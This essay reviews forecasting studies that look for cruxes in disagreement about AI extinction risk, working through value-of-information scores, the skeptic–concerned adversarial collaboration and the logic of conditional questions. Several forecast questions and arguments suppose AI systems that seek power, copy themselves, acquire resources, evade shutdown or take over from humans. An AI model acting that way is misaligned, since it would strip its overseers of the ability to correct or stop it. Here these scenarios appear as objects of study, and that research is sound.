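| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
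| Scientists expect a cheap extinction-level pathogen to become possible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The experts found the later questions more informative, with an average of 5.9% compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. This makes the dispute hard to settle soon, because the answers that would move the experts most are decades away.

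The ranking of the questions is unreliable. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts answered each one, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group. One superforecaster's answer accounts for most of the 3.55% for AI locking people out. This person put U at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 0.5%, but would raise their estimate of U to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of their total risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without this answer, the study's 2030 questions would average about 0.8% instead of 1.2%, still well above the platform questions' 0.12%, so their advantage over the platform questions is more believable than their ranking.

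Forecasters did not give stable answers either. Two months before the main survey, the same superforecasters had rated most of these questions in the one-minute round. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between their two sets of VOI scores was 0.03. In the one-minute round, they all scored the question about deep-learning revenue at zero, but it later ranked second. The forecaster who scored the question about AI locking people out at 25% had earlier given it 1.8%. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but mostly because of a few very high scores. Some of the changes may be improvements, because 20 minutes of thought should produce better answers than one, but it is unclear whether another 20 minutes would change the answers again.

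The scores of single questions can't simply be added up, because two events may provide some of the same information. To build a full tree, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring events. The seven who replied put U at 0.94% on average. They gave a 2.82% chance both that scientists would expect a cheap extinction-level pathogen and that AI would kill over a million people without an adequate response. If both happened, their estimate of U would rise to 6.21%, and if neither did, it would fall by about half. If all four events happened, they would be 10.7 times as worried as before, and if none did, 0.3 times as worried.

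The method takes a lot of work. Besides conducting the interviews, the researchers had to write 75 questions and collect hundreds of forecasts. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and writing up only one or two questions from each.

### Value of discrimination

VOI measures how informative a question is for one person. A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before, for example if a "yes" makes both more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

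They measure disagreement by applying the KL divergence in both directions. If Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b, their disagreement is

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

This is what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob is right, plus what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice is right. VOD is their disagreement now, minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

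A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, meaning its answer should bring the two sides closer together, while one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, whose answer should drive them further apart.

Alice and Bob usually disagree about P(C), so the formula needs a compromise. Rosenberg and colleagues convert both probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds. In their example, Alice is almost certain that AGI will arrive and Bob is almost certain that it won't:

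| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P(AGI) | 99% | 1% |
| P(U) | 60% | 1% |
| P(U\|AGI) | 60% | 60% |
| P(U\|no AGI) | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement now is 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will be at 60% and the disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% while Bob falls to 0.4%, and the disagreement will grow to about 1.5. Alice's odds of AGI are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. The expected disagreement is therefore half of 1.5, and VOD is about 0.52. Learning the answer should remove about 40% of their disagreement.

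But neither of them believes that AGI has a 50% chance. With Alice's 99%, the expected disagreement is close to zero and VOD is 1.27, so she expects the question to resolve nearly all of their disagreement. With Bob's 1%, the expected disagreement is 1.52 and VOD is −0.23, so he expects the question to increase their disagreement. The compromise is reasonable for an outsider who does not know which of them is right, but it can make a question look convergent when one of them expects the opposite.

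The *Conditional Trees* survey didn't ask directly about takeoff speed, but the same formulas work for the invented pessimist and optimist from earlier. The pessimist put U at 0.81 and the optimist at 0.10. Learning how fast takeoff will be would give the pessimist about 12% of maximum VOI and the optimist about 14%, both above the superforecasters' average for any question in the table. Their expected disagreement would fall from 1.12 to 0.80, a VOD of 0.33, or 29% of the total. The decomposition by weights and conditional risks attributed 19% of the gap to takeoff speed. The two percentages differ because VOD also depends on how far apart the two people are in odds.

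### What the scores leave out

The formulas need P(U|not C), but neither study asked for it. The researchers imputed it, meaning that they worked it out from the other answers. By the law of total probability,

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

In the example about AI that copies itself, this is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. Imputing the number saves time and keeps each set of answers consistent, but any mistake in the other answers carries over into it. If the forecaster had carelessly put the event at 60% instead of 35%, the imputed figure would be 8% and VOI would be about three times as high. The researchers also cannot tell whether the forecaster would agree with the imputed figure. Asked directly, the forecaster might say they would stay at 20% if the event did not happen, because nothing would have changed. This would contradict their other answers, and might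 show that they had not considered the event not happening.

Some sets of answers are impossible. If someone puts U at 1%, an event at 10%, and U if that event happens at 50%, the last two numbers imply that U is at least 5% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts for such contradictions and asked people to revise them. They dropped 13 sets, or 2%. Six were still contradictory, and in the other seven the imputed P(U|not C) was exactly 0% or 100%, which the researchers took to be a mistake.

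That low figure describes answers that people had already had a chance to correct. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts. A person can repair an inconsistent set by lowering P(C), lowering P(U|C) or raising P(U), and the choice affects the scores. Passing the check shows only that the numbers are possible together, so a forecaster who misread the question could easily pass.

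The same rule limits how far skeptics can move. P(U|C) can never be more than P(U) divided by P(C), so someone who puts U at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1% or more. If they thought the event was more likely than that, their estimate should already be higher. An event that would raise it to 20% can be at most 0.5% likely. A worried person who starts at 20% could consistently think that an event with an even chance of happening would raise their estimate to 40%. When skeptics say that no likely event before 2030 would worry them very much, this may therefore follow from their starting estimate, regardless of how open they are to evidence.

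One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had put U at 0.000001%, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic realized that, under the rule above, the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold. When McCaslin and colleagues asked about the sixteen combinations of events, two of the seven superforecasters raised their overall estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Thinking through the combinations could have shown them that their original totals were too low, but more than six months had passed since the main survey, so they may also have been reacting to the news.

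Finally, a high score does not show why an estimate moves or in which direction. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. If so, the two groups had very different scenarios in mind when they answered the same question.

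The experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's study implied that extinction is more than twice as likely if AI locks many people out of money, voting or travel than if it does not. Will Aldred, who had read the institute's summary, agreed that such an event would be a sign of dangerous AI, but pointed out that it might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that those experts might not expect this kind of event to provoke a strong response. It added that the concerned group in its other study would become less worried after a series of AI disasters with many deaths or great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

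The question's wording may have contributed to the puzzle. The expert who proposed the event had specified an inadequate response, but the final question did not specify one. Some respondents may have assumed that governments would do nothing, and others that they would crack down. The interviewers also had not asked whether the events in a tree would cause the change in risk or only be a sign of it. Finding out would require asking people much more about how they think the world works, and for most questions the studies collected little beyond brief explanations.

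### Conditional pairs and automated question writing

One way to avoid imputation is to ask about both branches. Metaculus (2023), a public forecasting platform, does this with "conditional pairs", in which forecasters give the probability of a "child" event if a "parent" event happens and if it doesn't. In an early example, users gave a 56% chance that the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below a trillion dollars if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus pointed out that two people can give the same forecast for each event separately and still have very different ideas about how the events are connected.

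When the parent question resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that occurred. The other forecast can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Forecasters could therefore predict well for the branch that occurred and still be badly wrong about the event's effect.

In August 2024 the institute opened Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions drawn from its study. The series contains the question about extinction, four of the most informative events and a conditional pair for each. Many more people can answer than the eight superforecasters, and readers can compare the two branches directly. But the series runs until 2100, and although the four events will be settled sooner, forecasters have little incentive to think hard about the conditional pairs, as with a bet on extinction.

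Language models can now do much of the work of writing forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system of AI agents that search the web, draft questions and add precise rules for settling them. Other agents then reject questions that are ambiguous, too easy or impossible to check. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, the system drafted about 14,000 questions and kept 1,499. An expert checked a random 100 after their dates had passed and found that three had to be cancelled. The researchers therefore estimate a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for questions on Metaculus. Professional forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted three quarters, considered 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

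The system would have saved McCaslin and colleagues a lot of work, but it does not choose questions for their VOI. Its questions also had to be settled within about three months, and they were mostly about matters with a public record, such as court cases and government policy. A panel's opinion in 2070 on whether alignment looks hard is much more difficult to define. Still, Bosse and colleagues found that breaking a question into smaller ones improved an AI forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, from 0.141 to 0.132.

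Dai and colleagues scored AI-written questions for informativeness, but the market prices they used showed only the effect of the answer that occurred. This is a noisy measure for a single question, since a good question may get its less surprising answer. Averaging over many questions gives an estimate of VOI that does not depend on what anyone says they would believe. A similar system could propose hundreds of possible cruxes about AI risk and discard the unclear ones with little effort. Experts and skeptics would still have to say how much the answer to each remaining question would change their views, the part of the work that the experts in *Conditional Trees* were least willing to do.

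## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts searched for cruxes together

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues paid 22 people, half of them skeptical and half worried about AI risk, to look for questions whose answers would change their minds about it. Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024, and a version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

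The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters discussed AI risk for months without persuading each other. Some readers blamed the conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore gave a smaller group more time, moderators and a single subject.

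### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The skeptic group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had said in the tournament that the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some members of this group. For this study, U meant that before 2100 AI causes human extinction or the start of a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

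The new project chose people for their opposite views, so its two groups were much further apart than experts and superforecasters usually are. In the tournament, the median expert gave AI extinction a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%, a ratio of about eight. In the new project, the concerned group's initial median for U was 25% and the skeptics' was 0.10%, a ratio of 250. The results therefore describe people near the two extremes, and more moderate people might have found different cruxes.

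The skeptics began by reading essays that made the case for worry, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, and discussion continued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

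The calls resembled double crux, except that a crux had to be a forecasting question, usually one with an answer due by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions, about 11 every two weeks, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. The researchers then developed the most promising ones into four more rigorous questions and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

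### How far the estimates moved

Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic's estimate of U rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, one corrected a typing error and one did not change. Half of the 22 participants ended a little closer to the other group.

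The discussions only partly explain the decline in the concerned group's estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited policy responses. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, which accounted for more than half of the group's total decline, and attributed the change partly to the shift in public attitudes. Another said they had thought more deeply about regulation, which the project may have prompted. A different participant went from 65% to 55% after reading the forum, but mainly because they gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without immediately killing everyone.

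The skeptics' changes were just as mixed. One became more worried after a conversation about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. The same skeptic later lowered their risk estimate to below where it had started, because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

Each group seems to have understood the other's case. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' lists were similar. For example, members of both groups wrote that killing every human is hard, and that alignment is a hard technical problem. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned view left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right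 for humanity to survive. The researchers did not ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them, and some participants complained that it did not.

Opponents who collaborate often fail to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, while the forecasters mostly exchanged arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this gave the forecasters little new evidence about what AI will do.

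Another commenter on the institute's summary thought the result counted against the concerned group. The commenter said that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move people with excellent forecasting records, and that people who have devoted their careers to AI safety may be biased towards it. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions covering much shorter periods, which were open for an average of 214 days in one large comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

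### The best convergent crux

The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The evaluators would have to test the models in the real world or in a close simulation of it.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, forming 121 pairs, and calculated each question's VOD for each pair. Among questions resolving by 2030, the one about replication and shutdown was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, was best for only seven.

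For the one-hour version, the middle-ranked pair was a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | KL disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| P(U) if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| P(U) if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 22.17%, so their expected disagreement after learning the answer is

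0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466

This is 5.35% less than their disagreement now. The same weights can be applied to the gap in percentage points:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The gap would therefore shrink by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they took 5.35% off the original 22.7.

A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, so all of the expected convergence comes from "no". The pattern was similar for the groups. If evaluators do not find these abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.8%, because several more years would have passed without the predicted danger appearing. If evaluators do find them, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic gave that outcome only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected convergence.

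Yael would not expect the gap to shrink. By the law of total probability, Yael's two conditional estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average to Yael's current estimate of 22.9%. Blake hardly moves, so Yael expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks "yes" is less likely and expects Yael to end up at 21.1% on average. The calculation shows a smaller gap only because it uses a compromise probability of 22.17% for "yes", which is lower than Yael's 31.5%.

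Their different expectations about the test (15% and 31.5%) explain very little of their disagreement. This difference accounts for about 0.9 of the 22.7 points, or 4%, using the same decomposition as for the pessimist and the optimist earlier. Almost all the rest comes from how dangerous they think AI is, whichever way the test turns out.

The question would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. Riley, a concerned participant, gave "yes" a 55% chance, while Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. Riley's estimate of U would rise from 30% to 35% after a "yes" and fall to 23.9% after a "no", while Flint's would stay close to 1.1%. Because they disagree so much about what evaluators will find, the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. For many pairs, though, the question would make no difference, and for a few it would increase the disagreement.

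The wording is also open to interpretation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong was unsure what evading shutdown required. The reader thought that, under one interpretation, evading shutdown would be much harder for a model designed for specialized hardware than meeting the other two conditions, and that humans would need a team of engineers to do it.

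### Questions that would widen the gap

The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The middle pair for this question was Riley and Claire. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would lower their estimate of U from 30% to 15% if it happened, or raise it to 33.8% if it did not. Claire, a skeptic who put U at 0.0000001%, gave the event a 1% chance and would not change that estimate of U either way.

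Their compromise probability for the event is about 4.8%. Using that probability, they should expect the gap between them to grow from 30 to nearly 33 points and their KL disagreement by 10.33%. Individually, Riley would expect no change in the gap, for the same reason as Yael.

These two examples help explain why some questions are convergent and others divergent. The skeptics' estimates were so low that they could hardly move in percentage points, so almost all of the change in the gap must come from the concerned participant. If the skeptic thinks an alarming event is less likely than the concerned participant does, as with replication and shutdown, the compromise makes good news more probable than the concerned participant expects, and the gap shrinks. If the skeptic instead thinks a reassuring event is less likely, the compromise makes bad news more probable, and the gap grows.

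Most of the divergent cruxes fit this pattern. Another of the strongest was whether the US would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant would become less worried if it did. The median concerned participant gave this a 65% chance and the median skeptic 15%, and learning the answer would widen the middle pair's disagreement by 7.1%. A question like this can be a divergent crux even when the skeptic doesn't object to the policies.

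### What each group wanted to know

Six questions had a median VOI of zero in both groups, so at least half of each group would not have changed their estimates whatever the answers. The questions included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps on its own, and whether Democrats and Republicans would come to differ sharply over AI.

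One of the six shows how a large disagreement can fail to be a crux. The median concerned participant thought there was an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them, and the median skeptic gave it 10%. But knowing the answer would not have changed the views of most people in either group about AI risk.

A question can also fail to capture the belief it was written to test. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important to the risk, but neither cared whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. One concerned participant said it would not be very difficult to demonstrate. Participants had only ten minutes for each of the six questions and gave brief explanations at most, so it is hard to tell how often a question failed because of its underlying idea and how often because of its wording.

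The table shows the median percentage of maximum VOI for some of the most informative questions due by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
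| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups' top questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the skeptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Investigating one group's uncertainties would therefore often do little to persuade the other.

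But the overlap depends on how the questions are ranked. The question about replication and shutdown ranks eighth for the skeptics by raw VOI but second by VOI as a percentage of the maximum. The skeptics' low probability for the event also lowers the question's VOI. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for the event, the median became about 120 times as large.

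For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate of AI risk would fall to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers halved theirs. The median skeptic's would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The skeptics would mostly ignore the alignment researchers, while the concerned group would give some weight to the superforecasters.

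Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply defer to their peers. They think participants more likely assume that if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds by 2030, something convincing must have happened. A question about whether peers will have changed their minds is therefore a poor guide to the source of the disagreement, because it shows whose judgment someone relies on but not what evidence would persuade that person or their peers.

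Many of the rankings are unreliable because each group had only eleven people. The researchers tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same participants. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, but most of the remaining order was noise. The consistency checks also excluded four sets of answers to the question about superforecasters, more than for any other question.

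Some answers changed a lot when participants had more time to think. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After up to ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of U at 37% if this happened. After an hour, the median was 17%, so an event that had seemed alarming now seemed reassuring. Individual answers after an hour varied widely, and included 6% and 90%.

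### Why the near-term questions explained so little

The groups' estimates stayed far apart even when both assumed the same events would happen by 2030, so they disagreed about more than what would happen by then. Even the best questions were expected to remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. Events before 2030 may reveal little about the 70 years after it, and participants may have imagined different versions of the same event. The project may also have missed the best questions. When the researchers took each person's most informative question, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. These scores were much higher than those for any question due by 2030 across a whole group, so people on the same side may have had quite different cruxes. But choosing each person's highest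 score from more than 30 hasty answers also favours mistakes that inflate the score.

The Forecasting Research Institute adds that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would help much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows that this is not always true. Such a question can exist when two people expect very different answers and learning the answer would change at least one person's mind a lot.

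No single question in the study explained most of the disagreement, but several events together might explain much more than any one of them. The researchers did not ask participants to suppose two or more events at once, so nobody knows how much their estimates would converge if, for example, AI could both evade shutdown and write better AI software.

### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about three bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of more than half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen in the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

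| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group expected most of the danger to come this century, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the next thousand years. Part of their disagreement about U may therefore be about when things will go wrong.

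Despite their similar totals, the two groups may also disagree about what will go wrong. For the period before 2100, the skeptics put most of their probability on human misery, with medians of 4% for misery that humans cause by misusing AI and 2.5% for misery that AI causes without human intent. They gave only 0.02% to AI deliberately causing extinction, compared with 12% in the concerned group. The survey did not separate the outcomes for later centuries, so extinction could account for most of the skeptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 or hardly any of it.

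The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. So the skeptics' low estimates of U did not depend on expecting people to survive in a few remote places.

The two groups gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The median was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

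The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need humans even after AI had mastered most cognitive work, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would also need physical abilities to gain power, and robotics might advance more slowly than software. AI developers might run out of useful training data. People might also develop powerful AI and choose not to use it widely. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

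This disagreement is similar to the one about takeoff speed, since it concerns how long AI would take to go from matching people at most work to overpowering them. But the researchers did not ask the skeptics how they would estimate the risk if the change came by 2045, or the concerned group how they would estimate it if the change took until 2450.

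## What "if takeoff were slow, what would your risk estimate be?" asks

Suppose a researcher had asked one of the skeptics for their risk estimate if AI displaced humans by 2045. The skeptic might consider what could have led to that, such as robots improving much faster than expected or governments being careless, either of which would be a reason for more worry. Or the skeptic might change only the date, keep their present views about robots and governments, and work out what follows. Both approaches are sensible, and they can produce very different estimates.

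"If takeoff were slow, what would your risk estimate be?" can be read in the same two ways. On the all-things-considered reading, you suppose that takeoff is slow and revise every belief that a slow takeoff would be evidence for or against. On the all-else-equal reading, you change only the speed and its effects, and keep your other beliefs the same.

### Two answers from one set of beliefs

Nadia, an invented forecaster, gives slow takeoff a probability of 0.5. She thinks takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment both depend on where AI systems get their abilities. If the abilities come from many separate improvements, progress will be gradual and engineers will be able to understand each part. If they come from one very general learning method, takeoff could be sudden and the result hard to inspect. She therefore puts the probability that alignment is hard at 0.4 if takeoff is slow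 and 0.8 if it is fast. The table shows her risk estimates for the four combinations.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the all-things-considered reading, Nadia weights each row by how likely hard and easy alignment are at that speed:

P(U|slow) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(U|fast) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

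On the all-else-equal reading, she keeps her present view of alignment. Her overall probability that it is hard is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and she uses that figure for both speeds:

Risk with takeoff set to slow = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

Risk with takeoff set to fast = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Takeoff speed appears to change the risk by 0.44 on the first reading and by 0.20 on the second. The difference of 0.24 comes from alignment difficulty. Hard alignment adds 0.6 to the risk at either speed, and Nadia thinks its probability is 0.4 higher in a fast takeoff, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

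The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(U|slow) is the probability of U when you find that takeoff is slow, and P(U|do(slow)) is its probability when something from outside makes takeoff slow. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely when you see a low reading, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. If b stands for a possible state of the background, here hard or easy alignment, the two formulas are

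P(U|slow) = Σ P(b|slow) × P(U|slow, b)

P(U|do(slow)) = Σ P(b) × P(U|slow, b)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. Statisticians call the second the adjustment formula. They use it to control for a background variable by calculating the effect separately for each value of the variable and then averaging. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the gap between the two results is important enough to have its own name, confounding.

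The second formula is correct only if alignment difficulty is background. For Nadia it is, because "hard" describes the problem itself, which extra years do not change. Her table already includes the benefit of more time to work on the problem, since the risk with hard alignment is 0.7 in a slow takeoff and 0.9 in a fast one. If "hard" instead meant "still unsolved when superhuman AI arrives", a slow takeoff could make it less likely by giving researchers more time. An all-else-equal answer should include that effect of speed. If the effect explained the whole difference between 0.4 and 0.8, the two readings would give the same answers.

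Two people with exactly Nadia's beliefs can seem to disagree about the danger at each takeoff speed if they interpret the question differently. The one who answers all things considered will report 0.34 for a slow takeoff and 0.78 for a fast one, while the one who answers all else equal will report 0.46 and 0.66.

The choice of reading also affects the value of information (VOI). Nadia's overall risk estimate is 0.56. Learning the speed of takeoff achieves about 15% of the maximum VOI by her all-things-considered answers, but only about 3% by her all-else-equal answers. The 15% figure is correct, because she would also revise her view of alignment if she learned the speed.

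Calculating the fast-takeoff answer instead of asking for it can make things worse. Suppose speed matters only when alignment is hard. The risk is then 0.5 in a slow takeoff and 0.9 in a fast one, but 0.1 at either speed when alignment is easy. Nadia's overall risk becomes 0.50. All else equal, she would answer 0.34 for slow and 0.58 for fast. If a researcher recorded only the 0.34 and used the law of total probability to work out the fast-takeoff number, they would get 0.66, which matches neither her all-else-equal answer nor her all-things-considered answer of 0.74.

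### What to keep when you suppose something

Philosophers have argued for most of a century about which beliefs should change when someone makes a supposition. In a 1929 footnote, Frank Ramsey described two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does. They add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis, which philosophers call the Ramsey test. Ramsey thought the two people were settling their degrees of belief in q given p. This is the all-things-considered reading, which people also need when they search for a crux.

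The test doesn't work for people who are certain that the supposition is false, because calculating P(U|slow) means dividing by the probability of a slow takeoff, which for them is zero. Ramsey wrote that for such a person, the question can only be about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses. Someone who is certain of a fast takeoff can still explain what ten more years would allow engineers to do, but has no P(U|slow) to report.

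The grammar of the question hints at which reading to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) compares "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." If Oswald acted alone and nobody else was planning to kill Kennedy, the first sentence is true and the second is false, because only the first holds fixed that Kennedy was assassinated. By analogy, "if takeoff is slow" invites an all-things-considered answer and "if takeoff were slow" an all-else-equal one. But philosophers disagree about how to classify conditionals about the future, and few respondents are likely to notice the different verb.

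Even a respondent who wants to hold everything else fixed has to decide what "everything else" includes. Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the example of a match. "If that match had been struck, it would have lit" seems true if we keep the facts that the match was dry and surrounded by oxygen. But the match did not light, and if we keep that fact, we have to conclude that the match was wet. Goodman called the facts we may keep "cotenable" with the supposition, but he could not define the term without using further counterfactuals.

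According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, facts that are each cotenable with a supposition may not be cotenable with it together. Someone might believe that AI will soon do all AI research, and that research done by AI will go a hundred times faster. They might be able to keep either belief while supposing a slow takeoff, but it is hard to see how they could keep both. The all-else-equal reading does not specify which to give up.

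Backtracking is reasoning from a supposition to whatever must have led to it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler. If you see that the sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but you can't infer either if you turned it on yourself. *A Theory of Structural Determination*, citing the philosopher David Lewis, says that counterfactuals about causes must not backtrack. An all-things-considered answer can include backtracking such as "If takeoff were slow, governments must have slowed it down, so they must be more competent than I thought", but an all-else-equal answer should not.

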